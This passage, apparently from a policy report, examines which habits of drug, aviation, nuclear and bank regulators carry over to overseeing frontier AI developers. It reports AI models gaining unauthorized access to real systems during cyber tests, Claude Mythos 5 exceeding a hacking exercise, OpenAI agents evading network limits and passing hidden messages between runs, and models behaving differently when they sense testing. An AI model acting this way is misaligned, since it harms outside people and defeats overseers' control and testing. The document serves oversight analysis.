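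METR had much wider access for two studies it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its safety framework. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, such as vague wording, but a drug reviewer would want to know whether it did so before or after seeing the results.

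In the other study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose that this had happened, so readers know that evidence is missing, unlike the doctors who saw only the journals.

#### When the totals add up but the test is wrong

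The drug reviewer's method depends on developers registering their tests in advance and submitting all of them, which nobody requires of AI developers. An AI developer can run the same evaluation a hundred times in an afternoon with slightly different instructions, and an outsider who sees one result can't tell how many others there were. The problem is more with the present rules than with the skill, and an agency could fix much of it by requiring a plan before testing begins and a full list of results afterwards.

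A more serious objection is that a reviewer can confirm every number and still miss that the test measured the wrong thing. METR's most important criticism of the February report was of this kind, rather than about missing answers. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that models could speed up AI research enormously without full automation, for example by running all the experiments while humans chose the direction. Someone who had spent a career on drug trials might well miss this. AI evaluators found these flaws, so the reviews show that AI cases contain the faults drug reviewers look for, but not that drug reviewers would find them.

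Even so, this judgment does best on the three-question test. The cues are present in AI developers' reports, since a missing or hand-picked result weakens evidence on any subject. Reviewers also learned to spot such results from quick and accurate feedback. Their skill is an explicit list of questions, which, like the law of large numbers, applies to any subject. A reviewer's feeling that a set of results looks too good is less likely to carry over, because it comes from having seen hundreds of ordinary drug trials. An agency can therefore trust a former drug reviewer who reports a gap in a developer's evidence, but it has much less reason to trust the same person's opinion that the model is safe.

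### Reading an organisation

Inspectors in many industries believe they can sense from how a company's people behave whether it is safe. They notice whether a junior engineer contradicts a manager, or whether bonuses depend on finishing early. They are looking for what is usually called safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how people treat safety when nobody is checking. The term became common after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

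Researchers mostly measure safety culture by surveying employees, asking, for instance, whether they could report a mistake without fear. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) compared the results of such a survey at 63 American nuclear sites with the sites' safety records. Sites with better scores tended to have better safety performance at about the same time, and possibly later. The strength of the relationship depended on the part of the survey and the measure of safety used.

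The direction of cause is also uncertain. Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) combined studies from many industries and found that injuries predicted employees' later survey answers better than the answers predicted later injuries. People who have just seen a colleague hurt will think less of their employer's attitude to safety, so their answers partly reflect past accidents. Among the answers, the most dependable predictor of injuries was whether employees thought management was committed to safety.

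Correlations between these surveys and accidents are typically around 0.2 or 0.3. On the same assumptions as in the bank supervisor example, someone using the scores to pick the more dangerous of two companies would be right between 56 and 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most of this evidence concerns everyday injuries such as falls and burns. Nuclear meltdowns and airliner crashes are too rare for anyone to test whether surveys predict them.

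There is little evidence that experienced inspectors notice more than a questionnaire would reveal, though they might. Bank examiners rely heavily on their view of management, but federal and state examiners disagree more about management than about any other part of a bank's rating. Nuclear inspectors have offices inside the plants, but the regulator's staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not recognize how badly the operator was handling warning signs. Rust and acid deposits had been accumulating for years, and the operator had persuaded the regulator to let it postpone an inspection. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

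#### Mixed signs from one developer

Events at Anthropic in 2026 show that an inspector of AI developers would find many familiar signs. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In September it announced that its first search had missed a fourth. It let METR's staff into its offices, and its August report described some of its own lapses. The lapses Mowshowitz highlights in *Anthropic Risk Report* include an instance of AI agents having access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

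Other signs point the opposite way. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test rather than as evidence about the models' goals, but later retreated from this position. The critic Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints. In reply, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the letter better, but pointed to other decisions in which it had put safety before profit (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

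An inspector who had read only the letter and one who had read only the September announcement would form opposite impressions of the same company. A candid developer also gives inspectors more to worry about than a secretive one. A company that had ten such incidents and disclosed none would look calmer. No one can yet say which impression better predicts safety, because so few companies build frontier models that a correlation between their cultures and their accidents would be meaningless for many years.

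This judgment does much worse on the three-question test. The cues exist in AI companies, but they predict accidents only weakly, even in industries that have studied them for decades. Inspectors also seldom find out whether their impression of a particular company was right.

Part of the skill still carries over as a method. An inspector can pick one piece of bad news, such as a test result that threatened a release date, and trace it through the company's records to find out who heard about it, how soon, and what they changed. A colleague can then check the findings. Intuition can still help the inspector choose which news to trace. If a former bank examiner feels uneasy after a meeting at an AI developer, checking further may waste a day but does little harm. An examiner who feels reassured should still check just as much as usual.

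### Investigating incidents and keeping reports coming

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but nothing ensured that the warning reached TWA's.

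The Federal Aviation Administration responded by inviting pilots to report such close calls. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA a form with their name on a strip at the top. NASA's analysts read the report, call the pilot if anything is unclear, then remove identifying details and send the strip back. If the aviation agency later learns of the violation from another source, the pilot can show the strip to avoid a penalty. This works only if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot filed the report within ten days.

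NASA has received more than two million reports, so the design clearly gets people to submit them. Crashes have become far rarer since the 1970s, but nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the reports, because airlines also gained better simulators and devices that warn crews when they are too close to the ground.

Crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board look for every condition that contributed to an accident, including training, fatigue and unclear charts, because removing any one of them might prevent the next crash. They do not decide who should pay or go to prison. Investigators get moderately good feedback on their conclusions. They can test a suspected broken part in a laboratory or replay a flight in a simulator, but when no similar crash follows, they rarely know whether they found the right cause or were just lucky.

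#### A test of the method on AI incidents

The Anthropic incidents show how these habits apply to AI. All four happened in tests from the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake left it connected to the real internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

A separate case made the faulty setup look like an incomplete explanation, though an investigator who stopped there would have agreed with Anthropic's letter to Congress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise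 in ways that affected real people and organizations. Accidental internet access can't have caused those actions. By the end of August, Anthropic had broadened its own account. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Unlike air crash investigators, AI investigators can recreate the same situation as often as they like to see how often the same behavior recurs. They can also change one condition at a time, such as what they tell the model about the internet.

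They also have trouble finding the incidents. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, and the company noticed them only in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

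A search that detects only 47 percent of incidents would still find four out of four about one time in twenty, since 0.47<sup>4</sup> is about 0.05. By the usual 95 percent standard, then, finding all four can't rule out that the search misses half of all incidents. This assumes that undiscovered incidents would be about as easy to find as the known ones, which is probably generous to the search. An experienced crash investigator would not know how to improve such a search, but might well ask how its designers knew that it worked.

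The strongest reason to doubt that aviation's reporting system will work for AI is that its confidentiality depends on there being many people who could have written a report. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report of a wrong turn near Denver doesn't reveal who wrote it. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a report about an agent that escaped from a particular kind of test may identify the company, and perhaps the team, even without names. Pilots also usually know when something has gone wrong, but an AI model can break into a system without any human ever reading the transcript.

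An agency could give people who report problems legal protection instead of anonymity, and require developers to search their logs rather than only wait for reports. The body that receives the reports should still be separate from the one that punishes, because engineers fear losing their jobs as pilots fear losing their licenses. With these changes, aviation's methods carry over well. People can follow written instructions for preserving records, looking for more than one cause and keeping blame out of the inquiry, even if they have no special intuition for AI.

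A crash investigator's hunch about the cause of an AI incident deserves less trust. It draws on years of experience with worn parts, tired crews and bad weather. Most of those cues are absent from a transcript, so the hunch fails the first of the three questions. It may still be reliable about the human side of an incident, since the faulty setup that connected Claude to the internet is the kind of mistake people also make in aircraft maintenance.

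### Supervising firms that know more than the supervisor

Bank supervisors watch a firm all the time, whereas an investigation starts after something has gone wrong. At the largest American banks, a Federal Reserve team reads internal reports every week and meets managers regularly. The team cannot know the business as well as the bankers do. It mainly examines how the bank identifies and controls its own risks, rather than repeating all the bankers' work, and looks deeper when the bank's answers seem weak.

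In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should supervise these companies, which means that officials can obtain a company's private information outside a formal investigation and have discretion over what to do about it. Wills favors this approach for AI because detailed rules would soon be out of date and many of the worst risks are still speculative, so strict limits now might sacrifice benefits for nothing. A supervisor can watch, learn and give informal advice at first, then delay a release or revoke a license if serious evidence appears. Supervisors inside a company could also learn about powerful models before the public does, including models that the company uses only for its own research.

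Wills offers no data on how well bank supervision works, but Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) do. Federal Reserve supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in each Fed district, so a bank can receive more attention than a similar bank elsewhere just because the other banks in its district are smaller. The study compared such banks and found that those receiving more attention made safer loans and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less.

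Supervision may have helped because supervisors spotted problems that the bankers had missed, or because the bankers were more careful when somebody with power over them was watching. These results do not show why it helped, but the second explanation is quite plausible, since a harsher rating alone leads a bank to raise its capital and slow its lending. If supervision works mainly because of that power, an AI agency would gain little by copying the visits and meetings without the authority behind them.

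#### Depth without power, and power without depth

Developers have begun to borrow the banking model. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to its employees', and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Akinai (2026) reported on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that in October the company gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and gave up any veto over their published risk analysis. By comparison, in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banks.

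Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banking. Gyges argues that METR has too few people, that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with such ties to a client might have to withdraw.

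METR has people who can read an evaluation and see what is wrong with it. A team of former bank supervisors with legal powers would have the authority METR lacks, but not this expertise. Supervisors work by asking questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" and judging the answers. In a bank, they can tell a sound answer from a fluent one because they know what a sensible loan looks like. If an AI engineer confidently explained why a model's safeguards will hold, they might not notice that the explanation left out the most obvious way around those safeguards. The company also chooses much of what supervisors see, and people who don't understand a system can't easily tell which document is missing.

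Wills accepts that supervisors need enough technical expertise to deal with developers, and warns that they may defer to an industry that knows more and pays far better. Wills also notes that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and drugs, where companies likewise know more than officials do, which suggests that supervisors don't have to match a company's knowledge. But those agencies employ engineers, physicists and doctors who know the basic science, and much of that science is settled. Even in banking, where supervisors understood the business, Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were apparently satisfied with its liquidity a few months before depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

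On the three-question test, the cue is clearly present, because AI companies also have to explain how they decided that a risk was acceptable. In any industry, a company that has no explanation, or gives a different one each month, is probably managing the risk badly. Bank supervisors had fairly good feedback on this, because they could return and see whether the promised controls existed. A good explanation may be reassuring at a bank, but it doesn't carry over as a cue, because a newcomer to AI can't yet tell a good explanation from a bad one.

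Much of a supervisor's method can carry over to AI almost unchanged, including recording every promise and its deadline, putting the same question to the board and the engineers, asking for the original document behind a summary, and going to more senior people when an answer doesn't arrive. Rotation is also worth keeping, because device inspectors' findings became less reliable when the same person kept returning. Supervisors should not rely on their sense of when to stop asking, which bank supervisors learned from banks. At an AI developer, someone able to find a mistake in an answer should decide whether to accept it.

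## Regulatory intuitions that fail with AI

Regulators hold beliefs about how risky products behave that they rarely state, because the beliefs are usually true in their own industries. They assume that an approved product stays the same, that it behaves in use as it did in tests, that its maker understands it, that few small accidents mean a low risk of a large one, and that danger grows gradually enough for a safety margin to protect people. All five assumptions are less reliable for AI. But some regulators come from fields where one of them had already failed, so they are less likely to rely on it.

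### The approved product stays the same

The pills in a pharmacy contain the same molecule as the pills in the trial that supported their approval. A drug company must get the FDA's approval before making a major change to its manufacturing process. Likewise, the Federal Aviation Administration approves an airliner's design, and every aircraft the manufacturer builds must match it. Evidence about a few tested items therefore applies to thousands of others. Inspectors also get good feedback because they can compare a batch of pills or a new aircraft with the approved version.

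An AI model can keep its name while its developer retrains it, rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to new tools, such as a web browser. Customers can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). After such changes, an old approval is weaker evidence about the product people use.

A model can become more capable without being retrained. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that laws with computing thresholds regulate the trained model, although tools, memory and extra computation now add capability after training. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5 percent of its attempts and can tell when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 percent. Anyone willing to pay for 50 attempts would therefore probably succeed, even though a reviewer who watched only one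 would probably have seen it fail.

Medical device reviewers at the FDA already have a procedure for products that change. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI device can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again. Some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

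Such plans suit a program with a narrow task. The maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans, for example, can say in advance that it will retrain the program for a new brand of scanner, and how accurate the retrained program must be. Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to plan for because its maker can't write tests in advance for abilities that nobody expects. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that these tools can accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks and respond differently to similar prompts.

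A device's maker may not control the changes, because many devices will run on another company's general-purpose model. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model, and asks how they could detect and respond to the model developer's updates. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency.

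Most of the FDA's experience with AI devices is with systems simpler than generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that the agency has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but, according to the health department, no generative ones. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, says the agency cleared a narrow language-model function in December 2025, so the two sources may be using different criteria. Either way, few device reviewers have had much practice with generative AI.

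The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, which have finished learning, from "learning" systems, which are still doing so. Engineers can check a learned system before it enters service, much like other equipment, but they must keep checking a learning system for as long as it flies. Frontier models fit this division badly. A model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, which makes it look like a learned system, but OpenAI's researchers found that most kinds of misbehavior varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next.

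Bank supervisors are probably the least likely to make this error. Because a bank can change its business at any time, supervisors re-examine it regularly and know that a rating becomes less reliable with age. FDA reviewers of influenza vaccines also have useful experience, because they approve vaccines updated for new strains almost every year without a new trial of whether the vaccine prevents illness. Regulators who have spent their careers certifying fixed designs have more to unlearn.

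### Products behave in use as they do in tests

Regulators of aircraft and drugs expect a product to behave in use much as it did in testing. A wing bends under a given load the same way in the laboratory as in flight. Drug reviewers expect a somewhat larger gap, since patients take their pills more regularly in a trial than at home, but the drug's chemistry is the same in both places. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent AI models, by contrast, sometimes recognize that they are being tested and adjust their behavior.

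Regulators of car emissions have dealt with a product that behaved differently when it was being tested. Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap in 2014 by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

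The Environmental Protection Agency had dealt with the same kind of cheating in 1998, when it reached a settlement worth about $1 billion with makers of truck engines that ran cleanly in the official test but polluted far more on the highway. Afterwards the agency used road tests mainly on trucks and kept relying on laboratory tests for cars. Its staff knew that a manufacturer could cheat this way, but they missed the next case for years because it involved cars. Experience with test gaming is useful to an AI agency only if its staff think to apply it.

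Bank supervisors know a milder version called window dressing, in which a bank improves its balance sheet just before it has to report. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, so its capital is 4 percent of its assets. If the bank cuts $20 billion of short-term lending on the last day of the quarter, the ratio rises to 5 percent, and the bank can resume the lending the next morning. A supervisor who averages assets over all 90 days gets $99.8 billion and a ratio of almost exactly 4 percent.

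Some supervisors measured banks only on the last day of each quarter. In a 2015 working paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Benjamin Munyan found that foreign banks withdrew an average of about $170 billion from one American short-term lending market at quarter-end. American banks had less reason to do this because their regulators used averages.

A regulator who knows these cases will want to see how an AI model behaves in ordinary use, over a period and at times the developer can't predict. Medical device reviewers may soon do something similar. The FDA's discussion paper includes an option that Innolitics describes as shadow deployment, in which a device processes real patients' cases but the people treating them don't see its outputs.

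People at Volkswagen wrote the deceptive software, so investigators who suspected cheating could look for the code responsible and for emails about it. But an AI model can behave better in tests even if no one at the developer intended it, and an inspector who searches only for a culprit may find none and wrongly conclude that the tests are sound. Volkswagen's cars also polluted on nearly every trip, so a few days of driving revealed the problem, whereas a sample of ordinary AI use will usually miss a fault that appears once in ten million conversations.

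Emissions regulators and bank supervisors should therefore be quicker than most to doubt a good test result. Structural engineers may be slower, because steel behaves the same whether or not they are watching it.

### The maker understands its product

Regulators depend on companies to explain their products. The Federal Aviation Administration even authorizes employees of aircraft manufacturers to do much of its certification work. This is usually sensible, because the manufacturer's engineers chose each part for a reason and know the design far better than the agency does. The agency can also check an explanation against a drawing, a calculation or a test.

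AI developers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than choosing the parts of a model themselves. They then study the result to find out what it can do. A company that builds a product on another developer's model may know even less about how the model works.

A developer can misread events inside its own systems, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) summarizes an account by a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were meant to be separate. Engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board,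 but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. If a supervisor had asked OpenAI in June whether the tests were secure, its staff might have given a wrong answer honestly and with confidence.

Aviation regulators also learned the risk of trusting a manufacturer, from the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave the plane larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail's stabilizer each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had countered it.

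Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter a malfunction. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS and set off several warnings. The crews lost control, and 346 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested in a simulator how pilots would cope with MCAS and the warnings together. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the Federal Aviation Administration had not been fully aware of how MCAS worked.

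Part of the trouble was dishonesty. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS. But Boeing was also mistaken about its own aircraft. It had meant every 737 MAX to have an alert for when two sensors disagreed. In 2017, after deliveries had begun, its engineers discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen an optional display. Boeing did not tell the agency until after the first crash.

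A regulator who studied this case would ask who at an AI developer understands the whole system and whether anyone has tested how it handles several failures at once. Those are good questions, but the answers may be less complete for AI. Investigators of the crashes could trace the sequence from the sensor to the software to the tail because people had written each instruction. Investigators of a frontier model can rerun the events, but may still have several plausible explanations and no sure way to choose between them.

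Rost contrasts frontier models with software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The vendor keeps its method secret, but any statistician could assess it if a court ordered disclosure. Rost argues that for frontier models, full access to the weights and training records is not enough for an overseer to assess the model. These conclusions come from one person's ratings of six systems of oversight, and Rost offers them as hypotheses. If they are right, demanding documents, which regulators have used to overcome secrecy elsewhere, will be less effective with AI developers.

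Drug reviewers are less likely to make this error because they often approve medicines that nobody fully understands. For example, the FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, when researchers could not explain how it worked. Reviewers base their decisions mainly on what happened to the patients who took the drug, rather than on the company's theory about it.

The FDA may apply the same approach to generative AI. Its discussion paper suggests assessing devices somewhat as the medical profession assesses doctors, with examinations, supervised practice and continuing checks, because the range of possible inputs may be too large to test. But a doctor who passes a difficult examination almost certainly also knows many simpler things the examiners did not ask about, and examiners can't assume the same of an AI model.

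### Few small accidents mean a low risk of a large one

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers have drawn these numbers as a triangle ever since. Many concluded that a company could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents, and that a company with few minor accidents must be safe.

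Inspectors have good reason to track minor injuries in workplaces where small and large accidents have the same causes. A loose step on a ladder, for example, may bruise one worker and kill another. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) examined records from more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death later.

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a low and falling injury rate in the years before 2005. On 23 March that year, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that BP's reliance on the injury rate had given a false picture of the risk of such a disaster.

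The refinery had received many warnings of the right kind. The same vent system had released flammable vapor in eight serious incidents since 1994, and most of the tower's recent start-ups had involved abnormally high liquid levels. But these events seldom hurt anyone, so they barely affected the injury rate. If a refinery hands out better gloves and cuts minor injuries from 29 a year to 3, the triangle implies that the risk of a fatal accident has also fallen by 90 percent, even though gloves do nothing to keep a tower from overflowing.

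AI incidents also have varied causes, so a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers about history is not necessarily less likely to break out of its test environment. Improvement can even increase the possible harm, because people give a reliable system more freedom. Suppose a company's AI agent makes a mistake in one payment out of 100, and an employee checks every payment. The next version makes a mistake in one out of 1,000, so the company stops checking, and nobody catches the remaining mistakes before the money leaves.

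In its framework for examining banks' use of generative AI and AI agents, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) suggests classifying a system's risk by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, it says a simple agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework also says that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

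Regulators can still treat small incidents as signs of danger, such as the unauthorized traffic at OpenAI in May, which hurt nobody. But they would be wrong to feel reassured when such incidents are few, particularly if nobody has looked for them. Inspectors of refineries and chemical plants are the least likely to make this mistake, because since the Texas City refinery explosion their industry has paid much more attention to counting leaks and safety equipment failures separately from injuries.

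### Danger grows gradually, so a margin protects

Engineers rarely know exactly how much load a structure will face, so they make it stronger than they expect to need. American rules generally require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Drug developers also leave a safety margin when they first give a drug to people. Under FDA guidance, they usually take the highest dose that did no harm to animals, convert it to a human equivalent, and start at no more than a tenth of it. Both methods work because harm usually increases gradually with load or dose, so a small error in the estimate doesn't cause a disaster.

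The method sometimes fails even in medicine. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received a new antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. All six suffered organ failure within hours, though they survived. The drug activated human immune cells in a way it had not activated monkey cells, so the dose that was safe for monkeys was the wrong basis for the safety margin. European regulators later recommended that developers of such drugs also estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, and base the first dose on that estimate.

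The danger from an AI model can rise suddenly even if its abilities improve steadily. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if any one of them fails. The chance that a model completes the attack is its chance of success at each step raised to the 50th power.

| Success at each step | Success at all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

An evaluator who tested only the whole attack would see a model with 90 percent reliability at each step fail almost every time, and might think there was a wide safety margin. If the next version reached 99 percent, it would succeed more often than not. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent leaps in AI ability result from the choice of measure. Evaluators who measured each step would detect the danger earlier. But real attacks let the attacker retry some steps and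 skip others, so the remaining margin is harder to calculate than in this example.

Models' abilities are also uneven, which makes it hard to infer one from another. In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks of seemingly similar difficulty. Consultants who used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did better work on most of the tasks. But on one task, which the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The model is now old, but the experiment shows that even skilled professionals can misjudge what an AI model is good at. A regulator can safely assume that an engineer who can't wire a lamp can't design a power station, but could miss a dangerous ability by reasoning the same way about a model.

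Thresholds based on computing power have a related problem. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Suppose regulators chose this figure because they expected danger at 10<sup>26</sup> and wanted a tenfold margin. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training in one design may take only 10<sup>24</sup> in another that does more computation when people use it. A model could then have the dangerous ability and still be well below the threshold. Ansari's figures are illustrative, but they show how a margin on one quantity can fail when developers can substitute another.

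A margin also has to be measured from an agreed limit. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products meet the standard. AI developers mostly set their own limits, and many are loosely defined.

People who handle nuclear fuel are perhaps the best prepared for sudden danger. They track k, the average number of new atomic splits that each split causes. When k is below 1, each starting split leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k) splits, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k reaches 1, the reaction sustains itself. Engineers commonly keep k at or below 0.95, and this margin protects them because they can calculate k reliably. A nuclear engineer who joined an AI agency would probably ask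 what quantity plays the same role in AI, and might be the first to object that nobody knows.

### Whether there is time to check

All five errors are easier to correct when a regulator has time to notice them. In the regulator's original field, the law usually provides that time. For example, a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA has finished its review, and the drug doesn't change during the review.

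OpenAI's study of its own models covered four releases in about seven months, or roughly one every two months. The table compares this pace with the length of some familiar reviews.

| Review | Approximate length | AI releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance of a device similar to an existing one (target) | 3 months | 1 or 2 |
| FDA priority review of a new drug (target) | 8 months | 4 |
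| FDA standard review of a new drug (target) | 12 months | 6 |
| Time between examinations of a bank (average) | 14 months | 7 |
| Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX | 5 years | 30 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many releases are modest updates and evaluators can reuse tests. Banks also stay open between examinations, whereas the other reviews must finish before a product goes on sale. Still, if a drug reviewer spent the usual year on a frontier model, few people might still be using the model when even an excellent report was finished. METR's review of Anthropic's August report was much quicker, but it appeared in October and assessed the risk as of July.

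Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish two reasons people may fail to check AI systems properly. The systems may be too complex for anyone to explain, or developers may build them faster than anyone can check them. They argue that the second is a choice, and propose that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long they allow for checking it. A company could publish these figures without revealing anything about its technology. The figures would show when checking was falling behind, but not whether it was effective, since a company can spend three months on useless tests. Developers would also have to agree on when building ends and checking begins for a model they update continually.

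Regulators sometimes work much faster when they have prepared. The FDA authorized the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, three weeks after Pfizer and BioNTech applied. It had announced in June how effective a vaccine would have to be, so reviewers did not have to settle the standard after seeing the results. People who worked on that review are less likely to assume that a careful assessment must take a year. But they had a trial with more than 40,000 participants and well-established methods for interpreting the results, and nobody has comparable evidence or methods for the worst dangers of AI.

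Another way to save time is to approve a product sooner and monitor it more closely afterwards. The FDA's discussion paper asks whether to accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before approval in exchange for better monitoring. Innolitics, which helps companies get such devices approved, strongly favors this exchange because a study before approval covers only one version of the model. Monitoring would also give reviewers faster feedback on their decisions. However, it detects a problem only after patients have been exposed to it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be. The exchange is reasonable for frequent and reversible errors but much less so for rare and severe ones.

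#### Rules that arrive late

Agencies also need time to write rules. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and its current guidance on change plans dates from August 2025. Covington reports that the agency accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, so reviewers decided on them for years without formal guidance. Reviewers may face the same situation with generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the August discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

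Bank regulators have a longer tradition of checking computer models. From 2011, American supervisors used common guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The guidance covered, for example, the formulas banks use to predict loan losses. In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced this guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it.

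The exclusion does not permit banks to use generative AI without controls. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the regulators left generative AI out because it is changing too fast for a fixed framework. The regulators promised to ask the public soon for information on banks' use of AI, but do not appear to have done so by early December.

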